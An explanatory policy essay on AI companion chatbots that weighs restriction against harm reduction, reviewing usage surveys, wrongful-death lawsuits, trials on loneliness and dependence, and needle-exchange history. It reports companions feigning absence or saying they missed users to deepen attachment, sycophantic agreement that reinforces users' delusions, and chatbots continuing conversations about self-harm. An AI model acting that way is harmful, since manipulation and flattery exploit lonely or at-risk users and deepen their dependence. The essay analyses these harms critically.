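# Harm reduction and refusal as policies for AI companions

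## AI companions and the two policy stances

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, exist mainly for such relationships. Others, such as ChatGPT, are general assistants that some people come to use this way. Since 2024, a series of deaths, including those of several teenagers, has brought these relationships before courts and legislatures. One response is to keep the companion, or parts of it, away from the people it may hurt. Another is to accept that people will use it and try to make that use less dangerous.

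Defining a companion by its use follows *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), which counts any AI system that provides companionship, regardless of what its designer intended. The definition has a practical drawback, since the same app can be a companion for one person and a spreadsheet helper for another. Lawmakers have to decide which products to cover, and companies have an interest in that decision. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. A law that covered only products sold as companions would miss ChatGPT, the subject of dozens of the current lawsuits.

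### How a chatbot becomes a companion

A language model on its own has no memory of earlier conversations. Companion apps store details from past chats and supply them to the model again, so a reply in June can refer to a worry from March. They also add a persona with a name, a character and a manner of speaking that stay the same from day to day. Replika users choose an avatar, a name and a type of relationship, and they can talk to the companion by voice.

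A companion is also available at any hour and will discuss the same subject as often as the user likes. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and conducted 30 interviews. Users of both products liked humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance and personalized replies, as well as qualities that no human friend has, namely constant availability and endless tolerance.

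Companies have a commercial reason to strengthen these features. J. B. Branch's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) describes companions that explain a slow reply by saying they were away, or apologize for nagging and say they missed the user. Branch argues that more attached users spend more time on the platform and are more likely to pay for a subscription.

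General assistants now have many of the same features as companion apps, which largely explains why people use each for the other's purpose. Manoli and colleagues found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. They cite earlier studies in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and another in which around 10% of Replika users turned to it for practical help. Someone who opens an assistant for homework is already familiar with its patient tone and constant availability, and can start confiding in it without any further step.

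People can become attached to a chatbot while understanding what it is. The people Manoli and colleagues interviewed formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but still cared what happened to it and worried about how it would go on alone. Emotional dependence is narrower and more serious than attachment. It means relying on the companion to manage feelings, to the point where the person loses control over their use of it or their other relationships suffer.

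### How many people use them

The most widely cited figures for teenagers come from a 2025 survey of more than a thousand US teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media. According to Issues in Science and Technology, 72% had used an AI companion at least once. According to Knox and colleagues, 52% used one at least a few times a month. The first figure includes anyone who tried a companion out of curiosity, and even the second does not establish an ongoing relationship. Among the teenagers who used companions, 18% used them for advice, 17% valued their constant availability, 14% liked the absence of judgment, and 7% practiced social skills.

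In RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a researcher on a *JAMA Pediatrics* study reports that roughly 1 in 5 young people now ask chatbots for mental health advice, up from roughly 1 in 8 a year earlier. Both fractions are rounded, and the researcher puts the increase at more than 40%. Asking a chatbot for advice is different from having it as a companion, but it is one way an assistant becomes a companion.

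There are fewer figures for adults, and most concern health. About one in six US adults use chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, according to *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy* (Eck, 2026). In a November 2025 poll, 12% thought it likely that they would use one for mental health support within six months. Account totals give a rough sense of how many people use companion products. Replika had passed 30 million users by August 2024, though this presumably includes many people who tried it and left. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general put Character.AI's American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

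In October 2025 OpenAI reported that over a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that include explicit indicators of potential suicide planning. This figure recurs in almost every policy discussion, and Eck recounts that the psychiatrist John Torous repeated it to Congress. It represents a fraction of one percent of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. It does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because people already in crisis also use it. But even a low failure rate would affect many people. If ChatGPT responded well to 99 in every 100 of them, about 10,000 a week would still get a bad answer. Policy analysts therefore care about total harm, which is the average harm per user multiplied by the number of users, as well as the risk to any one person.

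### The deaths and the lawsuits

The litigation began after Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 following a sexual and romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. People on the platform talk with characters created largely by other users. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The suit ended in a settlement and set off a wave of others, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company's monitoring flagged their son's messages about self-harm but that ChatGPT never ended the conversations.

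These complaints describe different failures. Garcia's concerned a chatbot acting as a child's romantic partner, which an age limit or a refusal to play that role might have prevented. The Raines' concerns a conversation that continued after the danger was visible. That could be a reason for the chatbot to stop, or equally a reason for it to stay and bring in a person who could help. The deaths made it urgent to have some policy but did not show which one was right. Whether the chatbots caused the deaths is also unsettled, because the accounts are the plaintiffs' allegations and a settlement leaves them untested in court.

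Character.AI settled several suits over self-harm and suicide in early 2026. On October 12 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Forty-two state attorneys general have moved to block the sale of the business, citing the privacy of children's conversations. On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the consumer platform at auction for over $32 million and would keep it running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The transfer excludes accounts of users under 18. The court is due to hear the matter on December 7 and 8.

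In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The suits depend largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it beyond the strict standards of product liability law, while the families argue that design choices favoring emotional intimacy over safety are product defects. Separately, a federal judge has refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

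State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safer than they were. They also cite some models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company intended to make users dependent.

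### The two stances and the range between them

Restriction keeps a product, a feature or a kind of conversation from some or all users. Harm reduction lowers the damage done by a risky activity without requiring people to stop it. The term comes from public health, and clinicians who work with chatbots already make similar arguments. Sabine Wilhelm, a psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Eck that patients are turning to these tools on an unprecedented scale and that "we have to meet them where they are". Torous, who also sees benefits in chatbots, thinks some people clearly should not use them at all. He compares these people to patients at high risk of schizophrenia, who should not use cannabis.

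Much of the disagreement depends on what one compares the companion with. Knox and colleagues define harm against two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed version of it. A lonely user might be better off with a badly designed companion than with none, and better off still with a good one. Restriction would harm that user, while harm reduction would help. The case for restriction is much stronger if no feasible redesign would leave the user better off than having no companion.

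Actual proposals fall along a range.

| Policy | What it does | What stays open to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Closes companions to everyone | Only substitutes beyond the law's reach |
| Ban for some users | Closes companions to a group, usually minors | Everything, for those outside the group |
| Refusal of roles or topics | The chatbot declines, for example, to play a romantic partner | The rest of the conversation |
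| Safeguards during use | Adds reminders, pauses or referrals to a crisis line | The whole companion, with interruptions |
| Information only | Warns users and parents of the risks | The whole companion, unchanged |

In this debate, refusal means a restriction that the chatbot itself carries out, by declining a topic or role or by ending the conversation. An in-conversation safeguard works while the person keeps using the companion. The two can overlap in practice, as when a chatbot declines one dangerous request, gives the number of a crisis line and keeps talking.

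Many advocates want measures from several rows of the table. Branch, in Issues in Science and Technology, would prefer to ban certain emotionally immersive companions for minors, by analogy with alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Failing that, Branch proposes independent audits before release, heavier liability, and crisis protocols that connect a user in danger directly to a trained human. The table has no row for audits or liability because they put pressure on companies without dictating what the user may do.

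Restriction can fail through substitution, when people shut out of one product turn to a less safe one. Someone who loses access to a monitored companion may find an unmonitored one or may call a friend, and the policy looks much worse in the first case. Harm reduction can fail by attracting more users. A safeguard that halves the average harm per user leaves total harm unchanged if the product's safer reputation doubles the number of users.

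### Who can act

A legislator, a company and a model can each carry out some of these policies, with different information. The legislator can bind every company in a jurisdiction and back the rule with penalties, but must write it in advance for people it will never observe. The company decides who gets an account and which features exist, and it can withdraw a companion. It can also impose age assurance, which means any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is an adult. It sees patterns of use that legislators can't, and it earns money from that use. Its policies may change under a new owner, so the buyer's promise to maintain Character.AI's safety standards matters to the people still using it.

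The model responds to what a particular person says, at the moment when something is going wrong. It usually cannot check that person's age or see what happens after the chat closes, and the company's training and instructions largely determine when it refuses. Still, the distinction is worth keeping, because a statute and a model can pursue the same end but fail in different ways. A statute that bars minors from romantic role-play depends on a reliable age check for everyone. A model that declines the role-play when a user mentions being in eighth grade can act on that clue alone, but it will miss every child who does not give one.

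### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone who, because of age, isolation, illness or crisis, is more likely than most people to be harmed by companion use or less able to protect themselves. Age is the easiest of these to write into law, but the cutoff varies. US federal law on children's online privacy gives robust protection only to those under 13, while a ban on companions for minors would set the cutoff at 18. Issues in Science and Technology cites research that the brain continues to mature into the mid-twenties, an argument that, taken alone, would also cover many adults.

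The other markers are harder to apply because they change over time and often aren't visible. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions. His father, who is now suing OpenAI, told The San Francisco Focal that the family had never worried. Apart from his age, nothing in that description would have put him in a high-risk group beforehand. Labeling people as high-risk by group will miss people like him and include many isolated or ill people who use a companion without trouble.

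Vulnerability can also be a reason for either stance, because an isolated person has more to lose both from a bad companion and from having none. A similar disagreement arose when the US Congress considered the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to extend online protections to older teenagers. Supporters and opponents both argued on behalf of vulnerable teenagers, and opponents said the bill could hurt these teenagers by cutting them off from communities and information they relied on.

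Calling a user vulnerable also affects whose judgment prevails, because it often suggests that their choice of companion is uninformed or involuntary. Interfering with such a choice is soft paternalism, which is easier to defend than hard paternalism, where someone interferes with an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. Few would object to interference when the user is a 10-year-old or is in the middle of a psychotic episode. But a widowed adult who knows exactly what the chatbot is and prefers its company in the evenings may simply be lonely, and loneliness alone does not show that the choice is uninformed or involuntary.

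## What companion use does to people

AI companions tend to make people feel better while they are talking. In randomized trials lasting from two weeks to a month, however, they have not reduced loneliness or improved well-being on average. Surveys that follow people for a year link heavier use to lower well-being, but lonely people are also more likely to take up companions, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The worst harms, such as delusions and suicides, appear in case reports and lawsuits, and nobody knows how common they are.

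### Relief during the conversation

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments on momentary loneliness, including some that De Freitas ran with colleagues. Talking with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than journaling or watching YouTube. This appears to be mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily sessions, the conversations kept helping, but the relief did not build up.

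People in long relationships with companions often describe larger benefits. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one young woman said her AI partner made her more emotionally stable and nudged her to take her medication. A young man said his companion had helped him manage anxiety and exam stress, and that he had then stopped his medication and left therapy. He described this as an improvement, but a doctor might well see it as dangerous, and we can't tell which it was from his account alone.

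### Trials lasting several weeks

Researchers have tested whether the relief lasts by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot every day. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so any later difference between them comes from the assignment or from chance.

For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano paid 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not at the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with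 other people. But the questions covered only whether participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to right now, so the scores could equally reflect a need the chatbot had left unmet.

This trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The participants also hadn't gone looking for a companion, and someone paid by researchers to chat with Replika may respond quite differently from someone who downloads it after a divorce.

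In another trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly paired fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. The result is still a good reason for a university to pair up its new students, though it has less bearing on a housebound person who has nobody to text.

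De Freitas also cites a more favorable six-week study, in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion were less lonely and had better well-being at the end than students given nothing. The benefit may have come from having any new daily activity, which a control group given word games or a journal would help rule out. The evidence is stronger for chatbots that deliver structured therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found the best support for the claim that therapeutic chatbots reduce symptoms in the short term, while the evidence that companions reduce loneliness over time was still emerging. A company that cites the therapy trials to defend a companion app is relying on evidence about a different product.

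The largest trial tested whether a warmer chatbot affects people differently from a colder one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activations to make five versions that differed in friendliness by measured steps. The warmest version joked, expressed emotion and claimed experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal topics or about UK policy.

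The warmer versions improved people's mood slightly more during conversations, but the advantage shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05); psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The effect on loneliness and social connection was also close to zero.

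Participants who talked about emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once. Those who talked about emotional topics looked no different from this group, while those who talked about policy had improved. They suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct damage. This comparison is weaker than the others because they did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Everyone used a chatbot at least once, so the results do not show how having a companion compares with having none.

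The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also lacked a comparison group that used no chatbot. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less with other people. Without a comparison group, either change could reflect the holidays or the season.

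Fang and colleagues reported that people using voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people using text. But they adjusted for time spent chatting, and voice users chatted for longer. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can distort a randomized comparison. A second abstract of the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The choice between voice and text probably mattered little.

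### Attachment and dependence

Average well-being barely changed in these trials, but attachment did. Kirk and colleagues borrow from addiction research the distinction between liking something and wanting it. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people using the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

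About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person will show it for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional, as they usually are with a companion. The pattern is based on trends in people's ratings and is far from a clinical diagnosis or the loss of control that defines emotional dependence. Still, it appeared within a month in ordinary adults who talked for no more than ten minutes at a time.

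Attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately warm and fell when it became effusive. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that peak. This suggests that companies could lower the risk of harm by making chatbots cooler in tone, and there was no sign in the trial that users' well-being would suffer. But people would find the product less engaging at first, which gives companies a reason not to do it.

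Guingrich and Graziano found less cause for concern. Four weeks after their trial ended, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing. Most people who were assigned Replika evidently did not find it irresistible. But continued use can be harmless, as it is with word games, and the continuation rate doesn't show whether the 22% who kept using Replika could have stopped.

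The amount of use also appears to matter. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The associations were small, but participants averaged only about five minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged just under 28, which would barely have met the three-hours-a-week threshold for the survey by Manoli and colleagues. The finding about heavy use is a correlation, because the trial randomly assigned the type of conversation but let participants choose its length beyond a five-minute minimum.

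### Why lonely users confound the surveys

Correlations of this kind are hard to interpret because how people already feel affects whether they choose a companion. Suppose companion users would each score 4 on a loneliness scale without a companion, while non-users score 2. If companions lower each user's score to 3, a survey would still find users lonelier than non-users, even though every user had been helped. This selection problem affects every comparison between people who chose a companion and people who did not.

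Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers check which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Feeling emotionally isolated predicted more social use of chatbots, and more use predicted greater isolation four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. But Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people went on to use chatbots more, and chatbot use had no significant effect on later connection.

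The evidence is therefore stronger that lonely people turn to companions than that companions harm people. Even repeated surveys can't rule out that something else causes both the companion use and the loneliness. A bereavement, for instance, might lead someone to talk to a chatbot in March and leave them lonelier by July, regardless of the chatbot's effect.

### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and to use them more for companionship. This continued engagement was associated with lower well-being. The researchers attribute most of the link to time with the companion replacing time with people.

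In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) give a plausible reason why such a replacement would matter: chatbots make only superficial requests of their users, who therefore miss the benefits of negotiating with another person and making sacrifices for them.

The data from Character.AI users are too weak to establish this explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as later chatbot use and later well-being. People may have seen their friends less because they were chatting, or chatted because they had lost touch with them. The effects were also tiny. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start would be expected to end up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being through continued use. Early use had no significant direct association with later well-being.

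Only 37% of the original participants returned, which could bias the estimates if dropout was related to how people were doing. Random dropout would only make the estimates less precise. But suppose heavy users who were thriving found jobs and stopped answering paid surveys, while heavy users who were struggling continued. The remaining sample would then show heavy use alongside low well-being even if companions had no effect. If the people doing worst had dropped out instead, the survey would understate any harm.

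Most of the dropout occurred because participants had left Prolific, the site used to recruit them. Nearly 60% of the original participants had done so, and Zhang and colleagues could not contact them. But those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than the rest, so the study provides the least evidence about the heaviest users. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning from their first answers and adjusts the results. They acknowledge that it can't fully correct for unmeasured causes of dropout. The study makes displacement a reasonable hypothesis, but is too weak to justify a policy on its own.

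### Severe harm to a small number of people

A few people can be severely harmed even when the average effect is near zero. If one participant in 100 fell by three standard deviations, a catastrophic decline, and everyone else stayed the same, the average would drop by only 0.03 standard deviations, well inside the margin of error that Kirk and colleagues reported for emotional health. Rarer events would probably not appear in a trial. If none of 2,000 participants had a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as about 1,500 per million users. Researchers also monitor participants for signs of trouble, which makes a trial safer than ordinary use.

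In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They found that a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content, and that the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence. Data on the average ChatGPT user are therefore a poor guide to the people companion policies are meant to protect.

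*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. In 63% of the conversations, users showed behavior associated with overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the companion's judgment. Visible harm appeared in 10.5%, or about 12 conversations. Many people evidently rely on a companion without obvious harm, and a safeguard that reacted to every sign of reliance would interrupt most users. These rates may not hold for users in general, since people who donate their chats are unusual and some harms don't appear in transcripts.

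Delusions are among the most alarming reported harms. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026), an editorial in a psychiatric journal, describes people who came to believe that they had made a great discovery, that the chatbot was a deity or truly loved them, or that it was spying on them. Typically, the chatbot mirrors the user's language, agrees with their beliefs and remembers earlier conversations, so it seems to share those beliefs and the user becomes more convinced. This is a dangerous form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Li and colleagues also list sycophancy among the risks of companions.

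Kumari and Otermans report cases in which intense use worsened symptoms in people with a history of psychosis, as well as anecdotal reports of delusions in people with no known mental illness. No epidemiological study has measured how often either happens. Some of these people might have become delusional anyway, since people with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their time. Caution still makes sense for people with a history of psychosis, because the proposed mechanism is credible and the consequences can be grave.

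Averages can also hide rare benefits. In a survey by Maples and colleagues, which De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. If even a fraction of them were right, closing the app could lead to deaths. But the figure is hard to use because it relies on people's judgment of what they would otherwise have done, and anyone the app failed to save could not answer the survey. It also can't be combined with the deaths in the lawsuits to calculate a net number of lives saved or lost, because neither figure has a comparison group.

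### Who seems to gain and who seems to lose

Isolated older people are the most plausible group to benefit. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not. The gap was 1.61 points among people with few social ties and 0.67 among those with many. Users who depended on the chatbot emotionally were lonelier than other users. The study surveyed volunteers only once, so it can't show whether companion use came before the difference in loneliness. Older people who manage to use a chatbot may also be more capable or better supported in ways the questionnaire didn't measure.

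By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that in the United States, people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The selection problem may explain some of the disagreement, since people often seek emotional support when they are already unhappy. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned their participants, and those with more loneliness and mental health difficulties reported no greater effect on their social lives than the others. But the Replika group included only 31 of these more vulnerable participants. It is still unclear whether isolation makes a companion more helpful or more harmful.

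Heavy users and people already attached to a companion seem more likely to be harmed. Fang et al. and Phang et al. both found that dependence rises with use, and in the 28-day trial, people who had used companion apps before became more dependent on ChatGPT. The association is fairly consistent, but its cause is uncertain because dependence also makes people use a chatbot more.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions. Posts about romantic partners more often described strong attachment, but posts about AI "coaches" and "guardians" more often showed signs of disruption to daily life and offline relationships. This evidence is weak because the researchers inferred all of it from what people chose to post, but it suggests that a rule against romantic role-play would leave some dependence unaffected.

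There is hardly any experimental evidence on minors, the group that most restrictions target. The trials described here enrolled adults or university students. According to De Freitas's summary of the Common Sense Media survey, about a third of US teenagers had chosen an AI companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation. That could mean companions are displacing friends and parents, or that some teenagers are talking about problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

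## How harm reduction works in public health

Public health workers developed harm reduction for people who inject drugs, and others have since applied it to smoking, drinking and sex. The evidence is strongest for the people a measure reaches, such as patients on methadone. Effects on deaths across a city or country are harder to show, and one prominent study found that needle exchanges increased deaths. AI companions differ from drugs in ways that make some of the methods easier to apply and others easier for a company to abuse.

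### Origins in the Netherlands and Britain

The idea of harm reduction predates the term. In the 1920s a committee of British physicians under Humphrey Rolleston recommended that doctors prescribe narcotics to some addicts, to reduce the harm of their drug use and help them lead useful lives. Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction*, traces the modern movement to the Netherlands, where a 1976 law separated drugs of "unacceptable risk", such as heroin, from cannabis. In 1980 users of hard drugs in Rotterdam founded the Junkiebond, a kind of trade union that negotiated with officials over methadone, clean syringes, policing and housing.

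Amsterdam opened its first needle exchange in 1984, before anyone there knew how far HIV had spread. According to *Harm reduction in the USA*, the city wanted to prevent hepatitis B after a large central pharmacy stopped selling syringes to drug users. HIV testing began a year later and showed that more than 30% of the city's injecting drug users had the virus. Every week, the health service delivered syringes in bulk to the Junkiebond, a drug users' union, which handed them out and collected the used ones. The number of syringes exchanged rose from 100,000 in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988.

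British health officials found a severe HIV epidemic among people who injected drugs in Edinburgh and much less infection in most other places. They set up pilot needle exchanges in several cities and learned that people would come only if the service was easy and pleasant to use. Liverpool opened one of the earliest exchanges in 1986. Doctors in the surrounding Merseyside region also continued the older practice of prescribing heroin to some addicts. Liverpool hosted the first international conference on harm reduction in 1990.

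### How the method works

Harm reduction starts with people who do not intend to stop using drugs. Brookings (2024) describes it as a set of strategies and a philosophy of meeting people "where they are", a phrase the psychologist Sabine Wilhelm used about patients and chatbots. Amsterdam's council asked its health service to find ways to reach "unmotivated drug users". According to *Open drug scenes*, a comparison of five European cities, the service sent methadone, a longer-acting opioid that replaces heroin, around the city on buses and dispensed it at police stations. Most American treatment programs of the time refused anyone still using drugs, which, as Marlatt points out, meant people had to abstain before they could get help abstaining.

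Next, staff try to remove the most dangerous part of the activity. Using a clean needle instead of a shared one protects a person from HIV, although the heroin is as dangerous as before. Some measures don't need the person's cooperation. *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy* (Single, 1996) gives the example of pub glasses that break into fine particles instead of sharp pieces. People may drink and fight as much as ever, but they are less likely to cut each other badly.

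A needle exchange also keeps people in contact with health workers, because they have to return for more. At each visit, staff can offer an HIV test or a place in treatment, and the person can say no and still leave with clean needles. Amsterdam offered methadone at several levels, and people could move between them. *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk* describes a low-threshold program that tolerated continued drug use, prescriptions from family doctors for people who had their use under control, and a clinic for those willing to detoxify.

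Abstinence remained the ultimate goal in Amsterdam, and Marlatt also treats it as the ideal outcome, but harm reduction doesn't make it the first step. Marlatt cites an advocacy group's rule that nobody should lose their main way of coping before they have another. For AI companions, this rule would mean finding an isolated user other support before taking the chatbot away.

### Total harm and the amount of use

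Making an activity safer can still increase the damage it does if enough people take it up. The psychologist Robert MacCoun set out a way to think about this in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998). A policy can reduce the number of people who engage in a risky behavior, reduce how much each of them does it, or reduce the harm when they do. Total harm is the product of the three:

total harm = number of users × use per person × harm per unit of use

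Suppose 1,000 people use a product and each suffers 10 units of harm a year, for a total of 10,000. A safety measure cuts the harm to 6 units each, so the total falls to 6,000. The gain would disappear only if the number of users rose to about 1,667, an increase of 67%. If it rose by only 30%, total harm would be 7,800, still well below the original total.

If a measure cuts average harm by a fraction *c*, use must grow by *c*/(1 − *c*) to cancel the gain. An increase of about 11% in use cancels a 10% cut, while a 90% cut is cancelled only if use grows tenfold. Extra users are therefore a much bigger problem for weak safeguards than for strong ones.

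Existing users may also behave less carefully once they feel safer, perhaps by using the product more often or in a more dangerous way. Researchers call this risk compensation. If it pushed the average harm in the example back up from 6 units to 8, a 25% rise in the number of users would cancel the gain.

The formula can't predict how people will respond to a policy. The US National Academies applied MacCoun's framework to tobacco and concluded that one usually cannot tell in advance whether a policy will reduce total harm. A policy called harm reduction may therefore fail to reduce it, and a policy aimed only at abstinence might do better than any other.

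The formula also leaves out who bears the harm. If the safer product attracted 500 new users, total harm would still fall from 10,000 units to 9,000, but the new users would suffer 3,000 units they would otherwise have avoided. That matters a great deal if they are children. The formula doesn't count benefits either, so anyone who applies it to companions has to add them separately.

### Needle exchange, HIV and overdose

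Most research on needle exchange concerns HIV. *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (Aspinall et al., 2013) pooled 12 studies covering at least 12,000 person-years. People who used exchanges had about a third lower risk of infection, although the margin of error just included no effect (pooled effect 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.01). In the six higher-quality studies, the risk was 58% lower (0.42, 0.22 to 0.81). *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary et al., 2017) examined 13 reviews and concluded that exchanges reduce HIV transmission, but found mixed results for hepatitis C. It rated only two of the reviews as having a low risk of bias.

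By contrast, *A Meta-analysis of the Association Between Needle Exchange Programs and HIV Seroconversion* (Mir, Akhtar and Zhang, 2018) found that people who used exchanges more had a 59% higher risk of becoming infected. This could be the same selection problem that makes surveys of lonely companion users hard to interpret. People who inject most often are in the most danger and have the most reason to visit an exchange. But selection can also make exchanges look more effective than they are, if cautious people are more willing to attend. Neither set of studies can fully separate the effect of an exchange from differences in who uses it.

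Comparing places avoids part of this problem. Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, compared 79 US counties where 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2% after an exchange opened, but deaths involving opioids rose by 21.6%. In Packham's preferred model, that is about one fewer HIV diagnosis and two more opioid deaths a year for every 100,000 residents. HIV is now treatable, so if both estimates are right, the exchanges did more harm than good on these two measures.

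Deaths rose most in rural counties and where exchanges opened after 2013, as fentanyl, a very potent opioid, was spreading. Packham suggests that free supplies, contact with other users and more lenient policing made injecting easier. Exchanges may also have done little to get people into treatment. At one in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral.

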